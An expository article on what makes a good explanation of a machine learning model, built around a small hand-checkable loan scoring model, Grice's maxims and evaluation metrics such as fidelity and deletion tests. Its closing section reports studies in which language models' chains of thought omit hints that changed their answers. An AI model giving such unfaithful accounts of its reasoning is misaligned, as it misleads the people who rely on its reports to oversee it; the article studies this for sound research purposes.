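# What makes a good explanation of a machine learning model: soundness, completeness, consistency, actionability, novelty and parsimony

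## What an explanation of a model is, with a loan example

A machine learning model is a procedure that a computer has fitted to past cases and that uses facts about a new case to make a prediction. These facts are called features. For a loan applicant, they might include income and the number of loans still open. The prediction is often a score, such as the probability of repayment, which the lender compares with a threshold to decide whether to approve the loan. Many of the most accurate models combine their features in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting the model, and the research field of explainable AI tries to explain such models. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of certain high-risk decisions, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) set out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

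*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Here the question is why the model gave this output for this input, which is easy to confuse with a different question. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "why did the system deny me credit" with "why am I not credit-worthy". The second question is about the world, and a model can predict well from features that have no causal effect on repayment. An explanation also differs from a justification, which in the textbook's terms argues that a decision was good and need not describe how it was made. For example, a bank that defends a refusal with default statistics has justified the refusal but has not yet explained how the model reached it.

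There is little agreement beyond this. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, and found that only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

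Six properties recur in descriptions of a good explanation, some of them borrowed from studies of how people explain things to each other. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) includes all six in its checklist. An explanation should be true of the model (soundness), cover enough of it (completeness), agree with other explanations (consistency), help the person receiving it act (actionability), tell them something new (novelty) and contain no more than they need (parsimony). The method that produces the explanation is called the explainer, and the person who receives it is called the explainee.

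### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender's model uses four yes-or-no features. It gives 3 points for a high income, 2 for a clean credit history, 2 for having few open loans and 1 for being 25 or over, and it approves applicants who score 4 or more. This is a scoring system, which *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes as a model that adds up a small number of features with whole-number weights. Experts have written such systems by hand since at least 1928, when one was used to predict parole violations, and algorithms can now fit them to data.

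Four two-valued features make 16 profiles. Suppose 50% of applicants have a low income, 30% have a blemished history, 10% have many open loans, and 20% are under 25. These percentages are invented, and the features are independent of one another, so the share of applicants with any profile is the product of the shares for its four values.

| Credit history | Open loans | Age | Points with low income | Points with high income | Share of all applicants, at each income level |
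|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Few | 25 or over | 5, approved | 8, approved | 25.2% |
| Clean | Few | Under 25 | 4, approved | 7, approved | 6.3% |
| Clean | Many | 25 or over | 3, refused | 6, approved | 2.8% |
| Clean | Many | Under 25 | 2, refused | 5, approved | 0.7% |
| Blemished | Few | 25 or over | 3, refused | 6, approved | 10.8% |
| Blemished | Few | Under 25 | 2, refused | 5, approved | 2.7% |
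| Blemished | Many | 25 or over | 1, refused (applicant P) | 4, approved | 1.2% |
| Blemished | Many | Under 25 | 0, refused | 3, refused (applicant Q) | 0.3% |

The model approves nine profiles and refuses seven. It approves a larger share of applicants, 81.2%, because most of the profiles it refuses are rare. A low-income applicant needs both a clean history and few loans to be approved, and 63% of low-income applicants have both. A high-income applicant needs only one of the other three features.

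Many of the examples below use two refused applicants, P and Q. P has a low income, a blemished history and many open loans, but is over 25, and so has 1 point. Q has a high income, but also a blemished history and many open loans, and is under 25, and so has 3 points, one short of approval.

### The forms an explanation takes

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. The most popular method, SHAP, calculates each contribution by averaging the feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. The contributions and the model's average output add up exactly to the output for this person. In a model that only adds up points, each contribution is the points the person got for that feature minus the average applicant's points for it. The average score here is 5.5, and P's attribution is −1.5 for income, −1.4 for credit history, −1.8 for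 open loans and +0.2 for age, which brings the score down to 1. Open loans lower P's score more than income does, although income carries more points, because having many loans is unusual.

A rule names conditions that together settle the output: the model refuses anyone with a low income and a blemished credit history.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Their definition holds every other variable constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. P's counterfactual would be "If your income had been high and everything else the same, you would have got the loan."

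A surrogate is a simpler model, fitted to imitate the one in use and shown in its place. It may imitate the whole model or, as in the widely used method LIME, only the model's behaviour around one case. A surrogate for the loan model might be "approve on a high income, refuse on a low one". This rule matches the real decision for 13 of the 16 profiles but only 68% of applicants, because it refuses low-income people with clean histories and few loans, a common group that the loan model approves.

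The newest form is a written account by a language model, a system that generates text. For P it might read: "Your application fell short mainly because you already have several loans open, and your income and credit history also counted against you." This form is attractive because few applicants can do anything with a number like "−1.8". *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes a real example, which tells a refused applicant that the 48-month loan they asked for is far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants.

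The translation can introduce errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues tried five language models and found plausible but false statements in the narratives. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a language model the four main factors behind a credit prediction, with their signs. In one case they audited, the text presented three of the factors as raising the risk when the attribution had them lowering it. This was a single case with a very small language model, so it shows that the error happens but is little evidence of how often. A subtler error is to add a reason why a factor matters, when the attribution contains only a number for that factor. In an example from *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026), the narrative reports that the amount of credit requested counted most towards a favourable prediction,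 and then suggests that a higher-than-average amount "may signal confidence in repayment ability".

In all these cases, the language model puts another model's attribution into words. A language model can also explain its own answers, but those explanations are harder to check because there is no attribution to compare them with. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested them by having other language models guess how a model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. Across 18 models, the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the wrong guesses, but about 5–15% of explanations led every guesser to the wrong answer. For credit, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that language models are better suited to wording an attribution that someone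 can audit than to replacing the method that computes it.

### Explaining afterwards, or reading the model directly

Most of these are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model is built. The loan model does not need one, because the lender can print the four weights and the threshold, and anybody can use them to work out their own result.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only readable models of this kind. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere could replace it, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten. Rudin prefers to call such explanations summaries of predictions. The argument is strongest against surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which are much narrower claims, and P's is exactly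 true.

Rudin's other premise is that simple models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data are structured and the features meaningful. If so, a lender loses little accuracy by using a simple model. The premise does not apply to every model, however. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, also prefer readable models where feasible, but they accept that nobody knows how to build a readable language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available.

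Explanations also differ in how much of the model they describe. P's counterfactual is local, meaning it concerns one case. The printed weights are global, meaning they describe the whole model. The rule about low income and blemished history is in between, covering four profiles and 15% of applicants.

People readily assume that a local explanation applies more widely. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a 32-year-old a loan and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving more than the stated sum cannot hurt her chances. The counterfactual guarantees neither, and with a complicated model both assumptions can be false. People can make this kind of mistake even with the loan model. P learns that a high income would have been enough, and might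 well pass that on to Q, who has a high income and was refused.

### What is true of an explanation, and what it does to people

We can check whether an explanation is short or true of the model using only the explanation and the model, but we need an experiment with people to find out whether it leads to better decisions or more trust in the lender. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists the usual automatic measures, including fidelity, stability and compactness, and warns that an explanation that does well on them is not always useful.

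Conversely, a convinced reader is poor evidence that an explanation is sound. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson to accept a diagnosis even though a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

Actionability and novelty do not fit neatly on either side, because they depend on who receives the explanation. Sokol and Flach observe that a refused bank customer can change how many loans they have open but not their age. Yet an explanation that cites open loans does not help a customer who lacks the money to repay one. They also say that novelty can only be judged against what the recipient already knows. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) describes a refused applicant who may have known too little to foresee the refusal, or may have expected the loan because of a mistaken belief. She would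 need a different explanation of the decision in each case.

Still, neither property is an effect of the explanation on P, because whether P could pay off a loan and whether P already knew that open loans count are settled before P reads it. Judging these properties requires knowing something about P as well as about the model.

### One sentence, six complaints

Suppose the lender writes to P, "You were refused because your income is low." Lenders might well write this, and P's income is low. But P could still object to the explanation on six separate grounds, one for each property.

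- Soundness: the model approves most people with a low income, so it is not obvious that "because" is true.
- Completeness: income accounts for three of the seven points that P failed to get, and the letter leaves out the other four.
- Consistency: SHAP, applied to the same refusal, put open loans first.
- Actionability: P may have no means of earning more, and the letter gives no figure to aim for.
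- Novelty: P knew about the low income before applying.
- Parsimony: eight words are certainly few, but they are the right few only if one reason is all that P needed.

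## How studies of human explanation led to the six properties

P could make most of these complaints about a letter from a clerk who had decided the case without a computer. Most of the six properties began as observations about how people explain things to each other, and researchers later applied them to machines.

### Grice's maxims of conversation

The oldest of these observations comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he treated conversation as a cooperative activity in which each speaker expects the others to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. He called these expectations maxims and sorted them into four categories.

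- Quality: try to say what is true, and do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice pointed out that people expect each other to provide as much as is needed and no more, in practical tasks as well as in conversation. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

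Sokol and Flach pair each of Grice's maxims with a requirement for machine explanations. They pair quality with soundness, quantity with parsimony, and relation with personalisation, which means fitting the explanation to what the reader knows and expects. They pair manner with a requirement to give enough context for the reader to see how far the explanation applies. Parsimony covers only half of the quantity maxim, because Grice also wanted speakers to say enough, which is closer to completeness.

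The neglected half matters because listeners infer more than they are told, so an explanation can mislead even if every word in it is true. Grice was mainly interested in how much people communicate without saying it, by relying on their listeners to assume that they are following the maxims. If someone says that a friend is doing well at the bank and "hasn't been to prison yet", the listener wonders what the speaker is hinting at. P likewise assumes that the lender's letter gives as much information as is needed, and so takes "because your income is low" to mean that income was the whole reason. The lender never said that, and it is wrong, since P also lost points for credit history and open loans.

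Grice gave some maxims more weight than others. He thought it worse to say something false than to go on too long. He even considered leaving the first maxim of quality off the list, because the others arguably apply only when listeners can assume the speaker is following it. He also saw that the maxims can clash, as when a speaker cannot say enough without saying something they lack evidence for.

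### Explanation in expert systems

Engineers were using these ideas in expert systems, programs that reason from knowledge written down by human specialists, long before the current wave of explainable AI. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an early expert system called BLAH, which kept a simple record of what the user knew and adjusted its explanations accordingly. Its designer justified this with one of Grice's maxims.

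In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) set out nine requirements, based on studies of how people explain and on their own experience of building systems. The first is fidelity, which means that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. They credit this requirement to William Swartout, with whom they had worked on a framework for expert systems that explain themselves. They concluded that the program has to generate its explanations from the same knowledge it reasons with, because text a programmer wrote in advance may no longer be accurate once the system changes.

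Several of the other requirements concern the user. The program should answer follow-up questions, have another explanation ready if the first fails, and take account of what the user knows and wants. The follow-up requirement came from studies of real advice sessions, in which people often did not understand the first answer.

One example is a program that advises programmers on their code and recommends replacing the command SETQ with SETF. The program has many differences between the two on record, but its explanation mentions only that SETF works on a wider class of variables, because this difference bears on the user's goal of making the code easier to maintain. It then defines one technical term that, according to its record of the user, is new to them. So in 1991 a program could already produce an explanation that was relevant, short and informative to a particular person. The explanation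 could also be faithful by construction. Post-hoc explanations of modern models have no such guarantee, so somebody has to measure their soundness afterwards.

### Miller's review of the social sciences

Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Because they know the models so well, they are poor judges of what a layperson will find useful. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and drew four main findings.

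**Explanations are contrastive.** People ask why one thing happened rather than another, though they often leave the alternative unsaid. One of Miller's examples is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Flies and beetles both have six legs, so the number of legs cannot explain why the program labelled a picture a fly rather than a beetle, but the number of eyes can. Similarly, suppose P's neighbour is also over 25 with a low income, but got the loan because of a clean history and few loans. P's low income cannot explain why the lender refused P but approved the neighbour, since both have low incomes.

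**Explanations are selected.** People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick out one or two causes, often the unusual ones.

Explanations are social, in that people adapt them to what they think the listener believes. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants gave different explanations to different listeners, and tended to cite whatever they thought the listener did not know.

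**People find causes more persuasive than probabilities.** A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Similarly, the lender could truthfully tell P that the model refuses 53% of applicants with many open loans, but P would still not know that the open loans took two points off P's own application.

The findings that explanations are selected and social support parsimony and novelty fairly directly, but the case for actionability is weaker. Miller cites work in which people judged explanations more by their usefulness and relevance than by their probability, and Sokol and Flach add that people prefer explanations they can use as guidelines for reaching the outcome they want. Completeness draws more on the work of Kulesza and colleagues, who studied people using a song recommender and reduced their advice to three principles: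 be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm.

Miller also drew on the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence. According to Thagard, people accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe, and, other things being equal, an explanation is better if it cites fewer causes and accounts for more events. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested part of this with a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight and is tired and nauseous. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one that combined three causes, namely that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. A preference for fewer causes is a form of parsimony. Coherence with prior belief is not one of the six properties, although the evidence that people want it is at least as good as the evidence that they want parsimony.

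### Two checklists and many names

Sokol and Flach collected criteria like these from computer science and the social sciences, and their checklist includes eleven of them as "usability" requirements. Five are soundness, completeness, actionability, novelty and parsimony. The other six are context, interactiveness, chronology (people prefer recent causes to older ones), coherence, a level of complexity that suits the reader, and personalisation.

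They put consistency under safety, with the risks that an explanation leaks private data or helps someone to game the model. They reason that an explanation should reflect the phenomenon being modelled, and that one that changes with the training run or the choice of explainer partly reflects the tools. This is an engineer's concern, since P gets only one letter and cannot notice the problem. How people explain things also gives little support for consistency, because the participants who explained George's assault changed their explanations to suit the listener.

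The other influential list is much closer to the laboratory. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, derived twelve properties from the literature and used them to classify how researchers evaluate explanations. Of 312 papers that introduced a new method, one in three offered only examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested the method on users. Their "Co-12" properties fall into three groups:

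- content: correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity (whether the features in the explanation are ones that people understand)
- presentation: compactness, composition and confidence
- user: context, coherence and controllability.

Nauta and colleagues' list includes neither novelty nor actionability. The closest property to actionability is context, which covers whether an explanation is relevant to the user's needs. No property corresponds to novelty, and coherence is closer to its opposite. One likely reason for both omissions is that Nauta and colleagues concentrated on tests that run without users, while novelty and actionability depend on the user.

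Even where the lists agree on an idea, they may name it differently. Sokol and Flach call an explainer "consistent" if it gives similar explanations for similar cases, and "stable" if it gives the same explanation every time for the same input. Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" for what Sokol and Flach call stability, and "continuity" for similar explanations of similar cases. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) includes similar reasons for similar cases under "clarity".

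"Fidelity" is more confusing because sources define it differently. Moore and Paris used it to mean accuracy. The health-care survey and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, define it as both accuracy and completeness. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), leaving out secondary factors lowers completeness but not fidelity, as long as what remains is true. If a regulator required "high fidelity", P's letter might pass if the term meant only accuracy, because the letter names a factor that did count, but it would fail if the term also covered completeness.

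| Property | Sokol and Flach | Nauta and colleagues | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Soundness | Correctness | Fidelity, faithfulness, truthfulness |
| Completeness | Completeness: how well the explanation carries over to other cases | Completeness: how much of the model's reasoning or output the explanation covers | Part of fidelity, in some definitions |
| Consistency | Invariance, made up of consistency and stability | Consistency and continuity | Part of clarity |
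| Actionability | Actionability | None; context is nearest | Usefulness |
| Novelty | Novelty | None | Surprise, abnormality |
| Parsimony | Parsimony | Compactness | Simplicity, brevity |

These are only a few of the names in use. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. There, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented a preliminary count of nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI, proposed in 160 publications. Speith stressed that many of the terms overlap or are synonyms, so the number of distinct ideas must be much smaller. Anyone choosing a test has to check what it measures, because its name is not a reliable guide.

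### Whether machines should explain as people do

The argument connecting the human research to these lists is that machines should explain things in the ways people explain them to each other, because people find such explanations good.

The evidence for the first premise is strong but too narrow to fully support the conclusion, because Miller reviewed only everyday explanations of particular events. An applicant asking about a refusal wants that kind of explanation, but a regulator examining the whole model may not. The findings are also less uniform than a short list suggests, because people do not always favour the explanation with fewer causes. In a study by Leddo and colleagues, people rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a likelier explanation of a trip to a restaurant than "Fred was hungry", although two facts together can never be more probable than either alone.

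Which explanations people find good depends on what they are trying to do. Vasilyeva and colleagues gave participants different tasks, such as sorting organisms into groups or working out what caused the organisms' traits, and participants preferred the kind of explanation that fitted their task. This is a reason to ask what an explanation is for before asking whether people like it.

The step to the conclusion is the weak point, because people also like explanations that are false. For example, the model refused Q a loan despite a high income. The true explanation is that Q had a blemished history, had many open loans and was under 25. Together these guarantee a refusal at any income, and the model would have approved the loan if any one of them had been absent. The lender could instead write, "Your income does not cover the repayments." This is simpler than the true explanation and more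 coherent with what most people believe about lending, but it is false, since Q got every point available for income.

Research on people suggests that this danger is real. Lombrozo found that people often chose a simpler explanation over a more probable one. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the psychological literature, includes the hypothesis that people will believe explanations are good even when the reasoning has flaws or gaps. It also notes that many findings concern what people prefer or are influenced by, rather than what makes an explanation objectively better. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites Koehler's finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true, and asks whether explanation systems should exploit such weaknesses or protect people from them.

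Miller's answer depends on the goal. If the goal is to give the most likely causes, then simplicity, generality and coherence should only help to choose among the likely ones. If the goal is to create trust, Miller would let them count "beside or even above likelihood". *Explainable AI* (2017), an earlier paper by Miller and colleagues, similarly suggests that simpler explanations may be more useful where trust is the main aim. Miller calls truth a necessary condition of a good explanation, but a footnote defines the condition as covering facts that are either true or "considered likely by the explainee". The false letter to Q would therefore meet the condition if Q finds the story about repayments likely.

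This second goal is hard to defend when the explainer's interests differ from the explainee's. Grice's maxims describe cooperation between people with a common aim, and a lender that wants fewer complaints does not quite share P's aim of finding out what happened. If the lender optimised its letters for trust, it would be optimising for P's agreement. Nauta and colleagues report a related worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match what users expect, and so can penalise methods that describe the model more accurately. If a model has learned something absurd from bad data, an accurate explanation of it will look absurd, and users may blame the explanation.

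An explanation of a model should be true, because someone can check it by running the model on altered inputs. Anyone can do this for the loan model with a pencil. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) remarks that wrong but high-quality explanations exist, especially in science, but scientists have to work with wrong explanations because nobody can look up the right one.

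A more modest version of the argument still holds. Miller mostly presents human explanation as a starting point, and it is surely a better one than programmers' intuitions. Grice wanted to show not just that people follow the maxims but that it is reasonable to follow them, given what conversation is for, though he was not sure he could. A designer can similarly ask whether each property helps the explainee to understand or do something, whether or not they like it. More recent frameworks tend to take this approach. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) requires an explanation to contribute to understanding for any representative member of its audience. *Unifying VXAI* bases the whole evaluation on fidelity, and *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* accepts that a good explanation may seem implausible at first, particularly when it challenges what someone believes.

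Evidence that irrelevant details change people's judgements supports relevance and parsimony as properties of a good explanation. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants were told that the facts had been picked at random, which suggests that people had assumed the extra facts were there for a reason. Grice had suspected that saying too much could mislead people in this way. The effect on judgement would matter even if people enjoyed reading the extra facts.

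Coherence is a less reliable criterion, because the explainee's beliefs may be wrong. Sokol and Flach want explanations to agree with those beliefs only when they are correct. If P thinks lenders consider only income, the most coherent explanation is the letter P received, which leaves P believing that open loans do not matter.

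## Soundness, or whether the explanation is true of the model

An explanation is sound to the extent that it is true of the model. *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh, Cyras and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as sound if the model behaves as the explanation describes. The letter that gave low income as the reason for P's refusal implies that low incomes lead the loan model to refuse applicants, and anyone with the table of profiles can check whether they do.

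Soundness does not depend on whether the model is right about the world. P might have repaid in full. In that case the model made a mistake, but an explanation that correctly describes how it made the mistake is still sound.

Models can even rely on features that are unrelated to the outcome they predict. Suppose a lender records each applicant's total pay for last month, including any one-off bonus, and also records the bonus separately. If employers hand out bonuses at random, the bonus by itself doesn't predict repayment. A good model will still use it, because subtracting the bonus from the total gives the applicant's regular pay. An attribution that gives weight to the bonus is therefore true of the model, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that bonuses affect repayment. *Explainable AI needs formal notions* (2024) objects that popular attribution methods systematically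 give importance to features unrelated to the outcome, and that popular tests of soundness favor methods that do so. This is a serious problem for a scientist who wants to learn about the world from the model, but the tests are right for P, who wants to know what the model did.

Soundness is also different from plausibility. Nauta and colleagues cite an example from image recognition, where explanations are often saliency maps, which highlight the pixels the model supposedly relied on. Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in any picture and contains no information about the model. Someone who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will easily believe that the model recognised the bird by its shape.

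In a University of Washington lecture, Lee (2022) describes a quick way to catch such methods by randomising the model or retraining it on data with shuffled labels. The altered model works differently, so its explanations should differ too. If they do not, the method is not describing the model. Lee adds that passing this check is little evidence that an explanation is correct.

### Checking a counterfactual or a rule

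Singh and colleagues define soundness separately for counterfactuals, rules and feature attributions, with at least one metric for each, because each describes the model's behaviour differently.

Counterfactuals are the easiest to check, because you can make the stated change and run the model. P's score rises from 1 to 4 with a high income, which is just enough for approval, so P's counterfactual is sound. The usual metric for a batch of counterfactuals is the share that change the output, according to an online catalogue by DFKI, a German AI research centre. Some researchers also measure the model's confidence in the new output.

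A rule's soundness is the share of the cases it covers in which the model gives the output stated in the rule. P's letter can be read as the rule "low income, therefore refused". The model refuses six of the eight low-income profiles, so the rule is 75% sound when measured on profiles. But the two profiles it approves are the most common and account for 63% of low-income applicants, so the rule is only 37% sound when measured on applicants. By that second measure, the opposite rule, "low income, therefore approved", would be sounder.

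Both figures are correct. The first weights every possible kind of applicant equally, and the second weights each kind by its share of applications. The lender could also get a perfect score by checking the rule only against people who received the letter, since only refused applicants receive it.

The rule "low income and blemished history, therefore refused" is 100% sound on any sample, because nobody it covers can score more than 3. For any rule with exceptions, a soundness score means little without a description of the cases used to calculate it.

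### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

The usual measure for a surrogate, often called fidelity, is how often it gives the same output as the model:

fidelity = cases in which the surrogate and the model agree ÷ cases tested

If the outputs are scores rather than decisions, the tester can compare the scores. Sokol and Flach suggest rank correlation, which measures how similarly the surrogate and the model rank the cases.

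Fidelity also depends on the cases used to measure it. The table shows the fidelity of the surrogate "approve on a high income, refuse on a low one" over the whole model, near one applicant, and near the decision boundary, where a small change in the score can change the decision.

| Cases tested | Agreement with the loan model |
|---|---|
| All 16 profiles | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| All applicants, in their real proportions | 68% |
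| P, and the four profiles that differ from P in one feature | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Q, and the four profiles that differ from Q in one feature | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| The five profiles that score 3 or 4, on either side of the threshold | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The surrogate matches the model in every case around P, so it would make a good local explanation for P. Around Q it matches in 80% of cases, but its one error is Q's own case, the one Q asked about. It is least accurate near the threshold, where applicants are most likely to be able to change the outcome.

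Even perfect agreement would not show that the surrogate computes its outputs in the same way as the model. Suppose everyone with a low income lives north of the river and everyone with a high income lives south of it. A surrogate that refuses applicants from the north and approves those from the south would match the loan model's decisions on real applicants as often as the surrogate based on income, even though the loan model does not use addresses. To detect the difference, someone would have to change an applicant's address without changing their income.

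How much an explanation may disagree with the model is partly a philosophical question. Rudin argues that any separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, and assumes that this disqualifies it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientists have never required strict truth, because they routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions such as a surface without friction. This is a fair defence of surrogates when their users know what has been simplified, as physicists know that real surfaces have friction. But P does not know that the letter describes a simplified model, and cannot learn this from the letter.

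### Deleting the features an explanation names

Because an attribution does not predict an output that can be compared with the model's, testers commonly check it by removing features from the input, starting with those it ranks highest, and measuring how much the model's output changes. *CID* (2025), which proposes a new way to measure feature importance, uses two standard scores of this kind. Comprehensiveness is the change in the prediction when the tester removes the top features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the change when the tester keeps only those features, and should be small.

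Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value, and the result can depend on the replacement chosen. P's attribution ranked open loans first, then income, then credit history. If the tester replaces P's points for each feature in turn with the average applicant's points, P's score rises from 1 to 2.8 for open loans, 2.5 for income and 2.4 for history, the same order as in the attribution. If the tester instead switches each feature in turn to its other value, the score rises to 3 for open loans, 4 for income and 3 for history. Income now comes first, so the attribution fails. It was very unlikely to fail the first test, because SHAP also measures each contribution against the average.

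Altering one feature at a time also misses combined effects. P would have got the loan with both a clean history and few open loans, but neither change alone would have been enough. Changing them one at a time would therefore show no effect from either feature.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists other weaknesses of deletion measures, including that their results vary with the predicted class and can conflict from one measure to another.

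A deeper objection is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Greying out half the pixels in a photograph, or setting an applicant's income to zero while keeping the large mortgage, may change the output because the input is so unusual, whether or not the deleted features mattered.

In reply, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. The tester removes the top-ranked features from every case in the training and test data, fits a new model to what remains, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new model has learned from altered inputs, unfamiliar inputs no longer explain the loss. By this measure, they found that many popular attribution methods for images were no better than ranking the pixels at random.

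However, ROAR tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. Suppose the data include both income and rent, which carry nearly the same information, and the original model uses only income. An attribution that names income is sound. But if the tester deletes income and retrains, the new model can use rent instead and lose almost no accuracy, so the attribution would score poorly under ROAR. ROAR is better at showing which features contain information unavailable elsewhere in the data than at showing what a particular model did.

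### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid deletion if they know in advance which features matter. They usually create artificial data in which one known feature determines the right answer, train a model on it, and measure how much the explanation overlaps with that feature. Baer and colleagues point out that an accurate model has probably used the known feature, but if it reached the right answer another way, a sound explanation would fail the test.

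Writing the model by hand closes this gap. We know that the loan model gives 2 points for having few open loans because it was defined that way. But an explainer that does well on a model adding up points for four features may do badly on a network with millions of parameters, and nobody can write such a network by hand.

### Explanations that come with a proof

Another approach is to build explanations that are sound by construction. One example is a minimal sufficient reason, a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other values are. If any value is removed from the set, the output is no longer guaranteed.

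To find one for P, start with all four values and try dropping each in turn.

1. Drop age. Someone with a low income, a blemished history and many loans can score at most 1, so the refusal is still guaranteed and age can go.
2. Drop open loans. The maximum rises to 3, which is still a refusal, so open loans can go too.
3. Drop credit history. Someone with a low income can score as much as 5, so history has to stay.
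4. Drop income instead. Someone with a blemished history can score as much as 6, so income has to stay.

The result is "low income and blemished history". If we had tried to drop credit history before open loans, we would have got "low income and many open loans", which is equally valid. Q's only minimal sufficient reason is the combination of blemished history, many open loans and being under 25.

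Neither of P's reasons needs a soundness score, because each is proved for every possible applicant. Such proofs can take a lot of computation, because each step must check whether any combination of the dropped features could change the output. In a model that adds up points, we only need to check the best value for each dropped feature. A neural network generally has no such shortcut, and with 30 yes-or-no features there may be over a billion combinations to rule out. Specialised solvers can often avoid checking them one by one, but no known method is fast in every case, which limits these explanations to fairly small models or particular types of model.

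The guarantee can also be stricter than the reader needs, because it covers combinations that never occur. If every real applicant with a low income also had many open loans, low income alone would be enough to determine the model's decision in practice. The method would still add a second condition to account for low-income applicants without many open loans.

### Whether readable models need the test

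Sokol and Flach hold that soundness "does not apply" where the model is its own explanation, because the same algorithm produces both the explanation and the prediction. This is correct if the explanation is the whole model. The loan model consists of four weights and a threshold, so an explanation that gives all of them cannot misdescribe it.

But few people receive the whole model. Someone at the lender, or a piece of software, selects part of it and puts it into words, and either step can make the explanation unsound. The letter to P came from a readable model, but its explanation, treated as a general rule, holds for 37% of low-income applicants. The language model that reversed the direction of three credit factors could have made the same mistake with factors copied from a printed scorecard.

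The printed scorecard may also differ from the program that makes the decisions. Sokol and Flach warn that an explanation method can lose its theoretical properties when someone implements it. If the scorecard gives a point for being "25 or over" but a programmer has written "over 25", every applicant aged exactly 25 will get an unsound explanation. The lender should therefore test the explanations it sends, even when the model is simple.

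### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers train recent "reasoning models" to do this at length. The model generates this text in the same way as any other text, and the text may leave out whatever decided the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers in this area usually call soundness "faithfulness".

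In the standard test, the researcher adds something to the question that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasoning mentions the addition. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with additions such as an answer attributed to an expert. The additions changed the models' answers, but the stated reasoning did not mention the additions.

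*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes that experiment and a larger one that Anthropic published in 2025. In the larger one, researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in the chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is sound.

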